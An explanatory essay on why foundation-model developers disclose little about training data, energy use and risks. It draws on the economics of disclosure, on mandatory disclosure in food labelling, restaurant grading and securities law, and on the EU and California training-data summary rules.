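Legal risk may also explain why companies publish more about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. Good capability results help sell a model, but Wan and colleagues note that risk results could invite lawsuits from customers who are harmed. Publishing a test that found a danger also shows that the developer knew about it, and a developer can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test.

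Liability can affect what a developer finds out as well as what it discloses. Dranove and Jin describe two theoretical papers, by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), in which sellers who must pay to learn about their products may collect less information once the law makes them disclose it. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. A duty to publish risk evaluations could likewise lead developers to run fewer of them, unless the law also required developers to carry them out.

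Jovanovic's objection to mandates is strongest when disclosure uses up resources, such as the time engineers spend measuring energy use. It is weaker when the developer's loss is someone else's gain. For example, if a developer publishes a data source and then pays an author with a valid claim, society loses only the cost of settling the dispute. Trade secrets fall in between, because rivals gain from seeing them but developers may invest less if they expect to lose them.

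### When buyers cannot interpret silence

The apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, but in some markets buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding bad news or has no news. Economists associate this explanation for silence with Dye (1985).

Now suppose, in the same example, that disclosure is free but a quarter of developers do not know their own quality. Their average quality is 0.5, and their silence gives cover to informed developers with poor results. Unravelling stops at one third, because buyers value a silent developer at that level and any informed developer below it does better by staying quiet. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of those are hiding poor results.

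Foundation model developers can often plausibly claim not to have the information. IBM and Writer say they lack information about how their customers use their models, and a developer that rents its computers may lack energy figures. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has measured the overlap between its training data and its tests. The Index sensibly gives credit to a company that says it lacks a figure and names who has it, because if honest developers say they do not know, silence from the others becomes more suspicious.

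Developers also have less reason to disclose information when there is no common way to measure it. Google told the Index team that no industry-standard method exists for reporting environmental impact. Without one, a buyer cannot tell whether a developer's carbon figure is good, so a developer with a low figure gains little by publishing it. The first to publish may even look worse than rivals that publish nothing. Any developer could pay to work out a method, but its rivals would share the benefit.

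Google's complaint has some merit, but the lack of a standard is a weak reason to publish nothing. A company can report a figure along with its method, as Meta did when it reported its training emissions under two methods. In the Index, Google also cited measurement difficulty for some questions about distribution channels and downstream effects.

Sellers may also share an interest in withholding information. Dranove and Jin, drawing on Milgrom and Roberts (1986), give the example of cigarettes. Even the makers of less harmful brands were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer with fairly efficient data centers could be reluctant to disclose its electricity use for the same reason, if a comparison with its rivals also drew attention to how much the whole industry uses. No evidence shows that developers reason this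 way, but under the theory each could have this motive without any agreement among them.

### People who are not customers

The illustrator who wants to know about her drawings may never buy access to the model. Electricity planners want figures from companies whose models they may not use, and a data center can raise a household's power bill even if the household doesn't use AI. Even if these people read every disclosure, they have no purchase to withhold. In the formula, their share a is zero, and when a = 0, any cost of disclosure keeps every developer from disclosing.

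The strongest reason to doubt that market forces will close the gaps about training data sources, environmental effects and effects on society may be that this information matters most to people other than the customers. Better-informed customers would therefore not help much. Developers probably still have some incentive to disclose, because companies respond to public opinion, partly through investors, employees and customers who care about such effects. Anthropic, for example, has found some reason to publish studies of how people use its models. But this pressure is indirect, and a developer can relieve it by choosing which facts to publish.

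### Why business customers learn more than consumers

Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on the Index, on average. In the example's terms, business buyers have a larger a. A company that builds a model into its product takes on some of the model's risks, and it can use details about training data and testing to choose a supplier. It can also read the documents once on behalf of thousands of users and refuse to sign a contract until its questions are answered. IBM advertises to such buyers by pointing out that competitors have trained some models on pirated data.

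Consumers have little reason to act on disclosed information. In a study described by Dranove and Jin, Jin and Sorensen estimated that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their health plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it affected, but only $1.11 when averaged over all the retirees. If so few people act on ratings of their own health insurance, a chatbot's users are unlikely to punish its developer for withholding the size of its training data.

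Business customers do not always need disclosure, however. Grossman shows that when quality is too costly to describe or verify, a warranty can replace disclosure. A car buyer cannot easily judge how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down. If the manufacturer covers the whole loss from a breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know how likely one is. If it covers less, buyers will suspect that it expects many breakdowns. The basic version of the argument assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure. That assumption fits foundation models poorly, because customers adapt and prompt them in their own ways.

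AI companies already offer something similar. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that some providers have kept up sales by giving customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses. An indemnity against copyright claims would protect a company that uses the model, but not the illustrator, and the company would have less reason to ask where the training data came from. Business customers could therefore press less for disclosure on the topic where outsiders most need help.

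### Is silence a choice?

IBM's near-complete disclosure, under the same copyright law as its rivals, supports the view of Wan and colleagues that company choice explains much of the variation in scores. But incentives also differ between companies. IBM sells to businesses, says its data is clean, and built a small, relatively cheap model whose secrets are probably worth less to rivals than those of a leading model. The theory would predict more disclosure from such a company, and it also fits Mistral, which lost all its upstream points when its flagship became a closed commercial model.

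These explanations come after the fact, though, and because nobody has measured the costs of disclosure, the theory can fit almost any result. Amazon also sells to businesses, yet it scored below average. IBM and Meta had similar scores in 2024 and very different ones a year later, and no obvious change in their costs or customers was large enough to explain this. The theory is better at predicting which topics stay closed than which companies will open them, and management priorities probably explain much of the remaining variation.

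How much choice companies have about disclosure also depends on the topic. Wan and colleagues write that, even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, every large upstream topic has one company at 0% and another at 90%. Their scores support this for two of the three topics. AI21 Labs satisfies 92% of the data-acquisition indicators and xAI none, and Writer satisfies every compute indicator while OpenAI and Anthropic satisfy none. But on data properties, such as the size and languages of the training data, the highest score after IBM's is Writer's 40%. On that topic, only IBM's score supports the claim that any company could disclose more if it wanted to.

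IBM's example also fits poorly with the unravelling argument, under which disclosure by the best sellers should put pressure on the others to follow. Most of the companies that the Index had scored before lost points in 2025. Tougher criteria explain some of the losses, and one year may be too short for buyers to react, but rivals have shown no sign of following IBM.

A high disclosure score also does not prove that a company's product is better. Dranove and Jin cite Edelman's finding that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that issued seals without much checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. IBM's record does show that a commercial developer can publish detailed information about data and compute and stay in business. It is much weaker evidence of how the same disclosures would affect OpenAI or Google, whose methods more rivals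 want to copy.

### Can insurers, auditors and investors do the job?

Tomei and colleagues, who advocate market solutions, look beyond ordinary customers and argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors could all give AI companies a financial reason to reduce risk. All four need information to set a price or make a decision, and they can refuse to deal with a company that withholds it.

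An insurer can charge more for a risky system or exclude some losses from cover. Tomei and colleagues cite owners of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, who replaced roofs and made other improvements when premiums rose. Insurance works best when losses are separate and past claims help predict future ones. AI is harder to insure, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. Insurers cannot easily look inside a model, courts have not settled who is liable for many kinds of harm, and one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many industries at once.

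Large buyers can make disclosure a condition of sale. The US Department of Defense already imposes cybersecurity requirements on its suppliers, and Tomei and colleagues suggest that buyers could similarly demand AI risk assessments. This is an alternative to a general mandate because a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. But the best examples involve a government with enormous spending power, so they show less about what a hospital could demand.

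Tomei and colleagues model an investor's aversion to risk as λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(sI), where I is the size of the information gap, λ₀ is the investor's aversion to risk when there is no gap, and s measures how the investor reacts to one. If s is positive, investors become more cautious when a company tells them less, so secrecy makes it harder to raise money. If s is negative, they take more risk when they know less. Tomei and colleagues plot both cases, with s at 0.5 and −0.5, but do not estimate which is true of AI. They associate periods of hype with low aversion to risk. If investors in AI companies behave that way, secrecy does little to hurt the companies' fundraising.

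Their case studies do not settle the question either. Zoom, the video-call company, hired outside security firms after its flaws had drawn public scrutiny. Investors pressed the oil company BP for fuller disclosure of its risks after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Both cases show that markets can demand information once a problem is public, but the regulator from the first section needs information about a severe risk before anything goes wrong.

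Auditors and certifiers could check claims that customers cannot, without publishing trade secrets. But the company they judge often chooses and pays them. Dranove and Jin describe this conflict of interest among bond-rating agencies, which may give generous ratings to win future business. Competition between certifiers can make it worse, because sellers shop around for the best result. Independent funding removes the motive to please sellers, but a certifier that sells its findings to the public may struggle to earn enough, since people can learn from the choices of those who paid without paying themselves.

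Less detailed certificates might persuade more companies to take part. *Coarse Grades*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that when certification is costly, a pass-or-fail grade can give the public more information than exact scores. Mediocre companies gain from sharing a grade with better ones, so more of them apply. In the earlier example (c = 0.1, a = 0.25), exact disclosure attracted only the top 20% of developers. With a pass mark of 0.5, those who pass average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Passing raises a developer's price by a quarter of that difference, or 0.125, which exceeds the cost of 0.1, so the entire top half would apply. The hospital would learn something about more developers but could no longer tell one that barely passed from an excellent one.

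Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, buyers, auditors and investors need standardized disclosures to compare companies and price risks accurately. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They propose standards for areas including data acquisition, energy and the allocation of computing power, the subjects developers now disclose least about. Their proposal therefore depends on closing some of the same gaps that a mandate would address, although an industry body could write the standards and large buyers could enforce them.

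Even a good standard would serve insurers' and investors' own needs first. An insurer cares about training data if a copyright claim could lead to a payout, and about electricity use if it affects a loss that the policy covers. It has no reason to share what it learns with illustrators or grid planners, and the developer may insist on confidentiality.

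## When has mandatory disclosure worked in other industries?

When customers, insurers and investors cannot get information on their own, a government can order companies to publish it. The United States has done this at least since the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and according to a review in The American Prospect, the federal government adopted 133 disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005. The results have been uneven. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen American and international policies and found that companies often published information that was incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to its intended readers.

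The disclosure rules with the best evidence behind them gave a verifiable figure to people who had a decision to make. Information about AI models' energy use could meet that standard, but most information about training data could not, at least while outsiders have no access to the data.

### From information to response

In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe the chain of events a disclosure rule has to set off. One of their examples is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which requires restaurants to post calories on menus. Diners have to see and understand the figures, and some have to order differently as a result. The restaurant then has to notice the change in orders, connect it with the figures, and respond by offering lighter dishes.

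A weak step early in the chain limits the effect of the later ones. Suppose half of 1,000 diners notice the figures, half of those understand them, and one in ten of those changes an order. Only 25 people then order differently, and the restaurant may not connect the change to the figures.

The final step can go wrong even when all the earlier ones work. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety may neglect the unpublished ones, or discourage high-risk patients who would worsen their figures.

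Disclosure can sometimes work without ordinary people reading the original documents. Journalists, consumer groups and ranking organizations can simplify complicated disclosures for them. Companies may also act before anyone has read a disclosure. Weil and colleagues cite research on drinking-water agencies that responded to a disclosure requirement in advance, presumably because they could guess how the public would react.

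### Fat in salad dressing

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which took effect in 1994, required a standard nutrition label on most food products. Labeling had been voluntary until then, so the law made it possible to test the unravelling argument. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change.

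Before the law required labels on all salad dressings, unravelling was only partial. Every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. Shoppers could guess that an unlabeled dressing was fatty. But unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could not tell a fairly fatty one from the fattiest. After the law forced the remaining companies to disclose, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

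The same thing could happen with AI developers. A mandate does the most to expose the worst companies, which otherwise benefit when buyers treat all silent developers alike.

Mathios's evidence covers only salad dressing and measures sales, not health. Americans were also growing more worried about fat at the time, which could have reduced sales of the fattiest dressings even without new labels. Still, those sales fell in a market where companies could already label their products cheaply and credibly.

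Mandatory food labels may matter mostly because companies change their recipes, rather than because shoppers change what they buy, according to Amber Waves' *Do Food Labels Make a Difference* (2007), an article from the US Department of Agriculture. Figures from the USDA Economic Research Service fit this idea, though the change didn't last. The share of new products with low-fat or no-fat claims rose from 9% in 1989 to over 25% in 1996, then fell to 10% by 2001, perhaps because many people disliked the taste.

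### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results on a card in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. Restaurants below 70 had to show the score itself. Cities within the county could decide whether and when to make display compulsory, so for a time some restaurants could hide their cards.

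In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie matched the inspection records with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of the rise came from changes in how inspectors awarded points. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary display by 3.25 points.

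Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Compulsory display then raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, and by 0.7% at B-grade restaurants. C-grade restaurants lost 1%. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard group that Fung, Graham and Weil direct.

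Inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could drive customers away, so Jin and Leslie used hospital records as an independent check. They found that the grade cards had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. A later version of the analysis by Jin, Leslie and others, *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations in Los Angeles* (Simon et al., 2005), put the reduction at 13.1%.

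The health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) reproduced the original estimate, then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added state reports of confirmed illnesses. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994 and 1995, just as the original data began. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases then fell throughout Southern California, whether or not a county had changed its grading rules. In 1998, the first year of the grade cards, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades.

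Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. It estimated that these imaginary grades cut hospital admissions by about a quarter, about the same as for the real ones. They also found that the model wrongly assumed foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the grades was about zero.

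The corrected analysis still shows a fall of 14% to 18% when it compares against the rest of the state and uses the original list of diseases. But that comparison includes northern counties that the outbreak never reached. When Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, a very common foodborne infection missing from the original list, the fall shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

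They did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures. Their reanalysis indirectly weakens the finding on scores, because the hospital data were the main evidence that inspectors had not just become more lenient. The revenue finding is unaffected. Customers noticed the cards and preferred restaurants with an A, which is better evidence of a response than exists for most disclosure rules.

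Meanwhile, nearly thirty jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, had adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and participants cited the health finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues traced. Healio (2018), a medical news service, reports research that associated the posting of letter grades in New York City, which began in 2010, with a 5.3% decline in salmonella infections. That is a much smaller effect than the one first claimed for Los Angeles, and given what happened to that claim, the association deserves some caution. Ho had earlier found that New York's inspectors scored so differently from one another that the grades were unreliable.

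### Financial reports

The strongest evidence for a disclosure mandate may come from the stock market. Until 1964, American companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules that had applied to exchange-listed companies since the 1930s. That year Congress required the larger ones to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publish regular financial reports, send shareholders detailed statements before votes, and report insiders' shareholdings and trades.

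The economist George Stigler had argued that such laws achieve less than private contracts backed by the threat of a lawsuit. On this view, if a company does not publish something, its shareholders must value the information at less than it costs to provide. George Benston, who studied the 1934 securities law, was similarly skeptical. Their position resembles Jovanovic's objection to mandates, with shareholders in place of customers.

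Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) tested it by sorting over-the-counter companies according to how much the 1964 law changed for them. One group of 240 had filed nothing and now faced all four duties. Another 738 already filed financial reports and had to add only the last two. They compared each group with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, for which nothing had changed.

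Between January 1963, before the law passed, and November 1965, when most companies had complied, shares in companies facing all four duties returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in the matched companies. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the gain at $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. Because other things can move share prices over three years, they also looked at the ten weeks around the news of each company's first filing. Companies in both groups gained about 3.5% in those weeks, with no unusual gains in the weeks before or after. An event that moved the whole over-the-counter market at once could not explain the result, because the filing dates depended on when each company's financial year ended.

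Shareholders evidently valued the information at more than it cost to provide, contrary to Stigler's view. Greenstone and colleagues infer that managers had not been running these companies entirely in their owners' interest, and that disclosure made it harder to divert money to high salaries or wasteful acquisitions. But they can't tell whether society as a whole benefited, since managers may have lost as much as shareholders gained.

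Financial disclosure influences managers in unusually few steps. Professional investors read the reports, share prices reflect what they learn, and managers watch the price. A model developer's customers have less to go on, because no daily price reflects the quality of a model's documentation.

### When other people bear the harm

Shareholders and diners use disclosure to protect themselves as buyers, but illustrators and electricity planners often are not buyers. The Amber Waves article notes that mandatory food labels usually do better at informing buyers than at reducing harms to third parties, such as farm pollution. Two other American rules show that disclosure can sometimes help outsiders too, though the evidence on one is open to doubt.

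Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 to make industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. People who live near a plant rarely buy from it, so they cannot punish it as customers. Reported releases nevertheless fell substantially after the register began, and Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public and press had responded. It is harder to know how much of the reported fall was real. Plants report on themselves and often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can lower its figure by changing how it estimates. It can also switch to a chemical that is not on the list.

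The second rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records, so the rule added no new facts. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. They found that including the records reduced safety citations and injuries, but also miners' productivity. Evidence from share prices and mutual-fund holdings suggested that the reports had made investors more aware of safety.

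If that is right, where a company publishes a fact can matter as much as whether it does. Records that were already public had more effect once they appeared in a document that shareholders read. The mine-safety rule also had an advantage over the toxics register because government inspectors, not the companies, had issued the citations.

### Labels without inspectors

Many people who want better documentation of AI training data take the nutrition label as their model. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) think these advocates have paid too little attention to how that label works in practice. Several co-authors, including Bommasani and Klyman, also work on the Transparency Index, so the criticism comes from people who favor disclosure. The paper's account of food labeling draws on the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling.

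In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped using random sampling to check them, in effect leaving companies to check their own. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

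The samples covered vitamins and date from the year the labeling law took effect, so they don't show how accurate today's labels are or whether the fat figures on salad dressings were wrong. The count of injunctions also leaves out milder measures, such as warning letters. But an agency that has stopped sampling cannot know how many labels are wrong. Doubts about accuracy persist. The opinion piece *America's Transparency Problem Reaches the Salad Dressing Aisle* (Sorenson, 2026) reports a July study that found substantial differences between the oils named on products, particularly avocado-oil ones, and the oils in them.

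Private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. No federal law lets American consumers sue over a misleading food label, so they have to sue under state laws, which is expensive. Competitors can sue under federal law, as the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink that it said misled buyers about its pomegranate content. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease.

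Penalties can also push companies toward disclosures that protect them without informing the public. When US law began to require labels to declare sesame, a common allergen, more products listed it, because wrongly listing sesame was less risky for a company than failing to list it. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could protect itself in the same way by stating that its training data "may include" copyrighted or personal material, but an illustrator could not learn from that statement whether their work was used.

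### The general case against disclosure mandates

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made the broadest case against such rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They called disclosure a "spectacular failure", mainly arguing that most people find the flood of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. A lawmaker may think of one short form, but people receive it along with many others. Borrowers taking out a federal home loan in the United States, for example, face about 50 disclosure forms, which Shen and colleagues say have not curbed predatory lending. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so requiring companies to publish them does little for most users.

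Evidence from other fields gives the critics some support. Ho and colleagues summarize research finding that report cards on nursing homes had only a minimal effect in leading patients to choose better homes. School grades affected house prices for a while, then lost influence because they fluctuated partly by chance. A study of report cards on heart surgery concluded that they had done more harm than good because they gave hospitals a reason to select healthier patients.

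Fung and colleagues accept that disclosure rules frequently fail, and some of the failures they describe are ones Ben-Shahar and Schneider also criticize. Unlike those critics, they conclude that lawmakers should design the rules better. The information has to be accurate, regulators have to keep ahead of companies that look for loopholes, and the format has to suit ordinary people. Weil and colleagues cite five-star car safety ratings and restaurant grades as formats that make complicated information usable.

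This reply relies heavily on Los Angeles. According to Ho and colleagues, *Full Disclosure* presents restaurant grading as the model of a good disclosure rule based only on the Los Angeles evidence. A 2014 review by Loewenstein and colleagues found little data showing that disclosure policies work, and it too singled out Los Angeles as the exception. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves once called the grades an effective "emblem of simplification", though by 2014 they doubted the claimed fall in illness. Without the health result, the case that a simple format is enough to make disclosure work is much weaker, although the effect on revenue still gives it some support.

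Disclosure can work even if ordinary people don't read it. Few shareholders read a company's accounts, yet share prices rose when companies filed them, because professional investors read them. Shen and colleagues recommend writing AI disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind, including journalists, academics and nonprofits. Some companies also improve once they know a figure will become public, even if few people look it up. The objection that people don't read disclosures therefore applies most to long documents for consumers. A chatbot user is unlikely to read a summary of training data, but a hospital's purchasing department or the lawyers for a group of illustrators might.

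### What successful rules had in common, and what foundation models lack

The disclosure rules that changed behavior had a simple measure that people could compare across companies, readers who could act on it, and some way to verify it. Restaurant letter grades, fat content per serving and audited balance sheets all met these conditions. In several cases, the measurements existed before the disclosure rule. Los Angeles already inspected its restaurants and the federal government already kept mine safety records, and the rules put the results where people would see them. No comparable inspectorate collects facts about training data or how people use AI models, so a disclosure law for developers has to establish the measurements as well as require their publication.

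Weil and colleagues say governments should look for tools other than disclosure when there is no agreed measure, when officials cannot explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency is too weak to run the system. The table gives a judgment of how the main kinds of information about foundation models compare with the successful cases.

| Information | Simple, comparable measure? | Reader who can act? | Could an outsider check it? |
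|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and energy | Possible, but developers have no agreed method | Yes: electricity planners and regulators | Yes, from meters and cloud-computing bills |
| Sources of training data | No, because data does not vary along one scale | Yes: rightsholders, if the detail is fine enough | Hardly, without access to the data |
| Test results | Partly; scores exist, but overlap with training data distorts them | Yes: business customers | Yes, if the code and prompts are public |
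| Amount and kinds of use | Possible, with common definitions | Yes: planners and researchers | Only from company records |
| Severe risks | No agreed scale | Yes: regulators | Partly, by testers with enough access |

Among the things developers could disclose about foundation models, energy use is the most similar to the cases where disclosure has worked. It has a natural unit, a utility can meter it, and planners know what they would do with the figure. There is no shared method for counting it, but governments have created such methods before. Fuel-economy labels on American cars, for example, report standardized figures and show how each car compares with others, which is roughly what a buyer would need to judge a model's energy use.

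Disclosures about training data are the hardest to check. Anyone can have a laboratory measure the fat in a bottle of salad dressing, but testing a model cannot show that a text was absent from its training data. The model may have memorized the text without ever reproducing it. An outsider also cannot tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data or what a company paid its data workers. Shen and colleagues conclude that the general statistics current rules require, such as the approximate number of data points, are too broad to verify from the model alone.

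For disclosure to work, people also need alternatives. A diner who sees a C grade can walk to the next restaurant. Shen and colleagues point out that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects after learning this through disclosure may find no capable model trained differently. Severe risks pose a related problem because they could harm people who never chose the model, and a regulator would have to act for them.

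Penalties are the only condition that lawmakers can meet without help from technology. They work only if the expected fine exceeds what honest disclosure would cost the company. If accurate disclosure of its data sources would expose a developer to $10 million in claims, and a regulator catches one in a hundred false or missing disclosures, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make honesty cheaper. If the regulator caught one in four, a fine above $40 million would be enough. Frequent inspection can therefore replace very large fines, but the FDA's record on food labels shows how easily an agency can let inspection lapse.

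## Have training-data laws shown what models are trained on?

The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, although outsiders can check such disclosures less easily than almost anything else developers might publish. The largest American developers have responded to California's law with short, general statements. In Europe, researchers who searched in January 2026 found no summary from any major developer. Neither law requires a developer to tell the illustrator from the first section whether it trained on her drawings.

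### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise and enforce their rights.

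The European Commission issued its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on July 24, nine days before the duty took effect. The template has three parts. In the first, a developer identifies itself and the model, and picks one of three very broad ranges for the amount of text, images or other material it used. In the second, it lists or describes its data sources. The third covers processing, including limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content.

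How much a developer must disclose about a source depends on the kind of source. It must name large public datasets. For web pages, it must identify its crawlers, their purpose and the period of collection, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies need list only the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Licensed data needs little description because, the Commission reasons, the rightsholders already know about the licenses they signed. That reasoning fails for an illustrator whose pictures a stock-image site or social network has licensed on her behalf. A developer must name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

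Developers do not have to publish the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. The Commission argues that the Act requires only a "summary", so requiring a list of works would go beyond the law. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used a particular work.

### California's twelve categories

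The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must post documentation on their websites about the data they used to train, test or fine-tune a system. It has to include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers:

1. their sources or owners;
2. how they further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be in general ranges;
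4. the types of data points;
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of customers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose;
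10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates when the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

A developer can answer five of the twelve items (5 to 8 and 12) with a yes or no. The bill became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues report that industry groups objected that it was technically unworkable and did too little to protect trade secrets. A committee then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", and the Senate allowed developers to give the number of data points in general ranges.

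The law's supporters had several aims. One committee wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases, while another hoped the law would reduce bias and false outputs and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data lay behind systems that might evaluate them. One high-level summary seems unlikely to serve all these aims.

The law applies to more than the largest developers. Shen and colleagues write that a late amendment limited the duty to a system's original developer, but the enacted text also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, including by fine-tuning. Three lawyers, Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026), read the enacted text this way in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

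The hospital that wants to summarize patient records may benefit less from the law. The law's definition of "members of the public" excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a tool built only for clinicians appears to fall outside it. The hospital would then have to rely on whatever the underlying model's developer had posted.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI models on the EU market | Generative AI systems and services released since January 1, 2022 and publicly available to Californians, free or paid |
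| Detail on sources | Names of large public datasets and top scraped domains; descriptions of the rest | High-level summary |
| Format | Compulsory template | None |
| Deadline | On release for models placed on the market since August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for older ones | January 1, 2026, then before each new system or substantial modification |
| Exemptions | None for open-source models; shorter domain list for smaller companies | Systems solely for security and integrity, or solely for operating aircraft in national airspace; defense systems available only to a federal entity |
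| Enforcer | AI Office, since August 2, 2026 | None named; probably the state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation, under general unfair-competition law |

Anyone who wants to study well-known models may have to wait for their European summaries. Most of the flagship models that the Transparency Index scored in 2025 were released before August of that year, so their summaries are not due until August 2027. California's law, by contrast, covers systems released since 2022.

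### What developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements under California's law. OpenAI's is short and describes its data in broad terms, listing "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of having their data used for training.

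Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Gemini to Search and YouTube. In it, Google acknowledges that its datasets may contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and that some include personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three and includes some information on how the company acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues judge that Anthropic tried to cover every category, but they conclude that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

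xAI sued to block AB 2013, lost in a federal court, and was appealing by October 2026.

There is less evidence from Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every training-data summary that developers had published under EU rules by January 12, 2026, and found five. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new versions of their models since the duty to publish began.

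Two differences may explain the contrast with California. European fines are much larger, but the AI Office could not impose any until August 2026, so a developer that published nothing ran no immediate risk of a fine. The European form also demands more detail. A developer can satisfy California, or try to, with a few paragraphs, while Europe requires a specific list of scraped domains that publishers' lawyers would read closely. One count from each side isn't enough to tell whether the delay in fines or the extra detail mattered more. The major developers may have published European summaries since August.

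Blankvoort and colleagues also developed 242 questions for grading summaries on clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and ease of comprehension. Scraped data has 46 questions, more than any other data source. Outsiders can answer most of the 242 questions from the summary alone, but they cannot check correctness because they cannot compare the summary with the data.

### What the illustrator would learn

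Suppose OpenAI developed the image generator the illustrator wants to know about. She learns from the company's Californian statement that it trains on public data, which she probably assumed. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, criticizes OpenAI for not explicitly telling copyright holders whether its training data includes their property.

A direct answer to California's question about copyright would hardly help her either. Copyright protects a picture from the moment someone makes it, so any developer that trains on large parts of the web has almost certainly used protected material. Google's admission that it may have done so is mostly honest, but it applies equally to millions of people.

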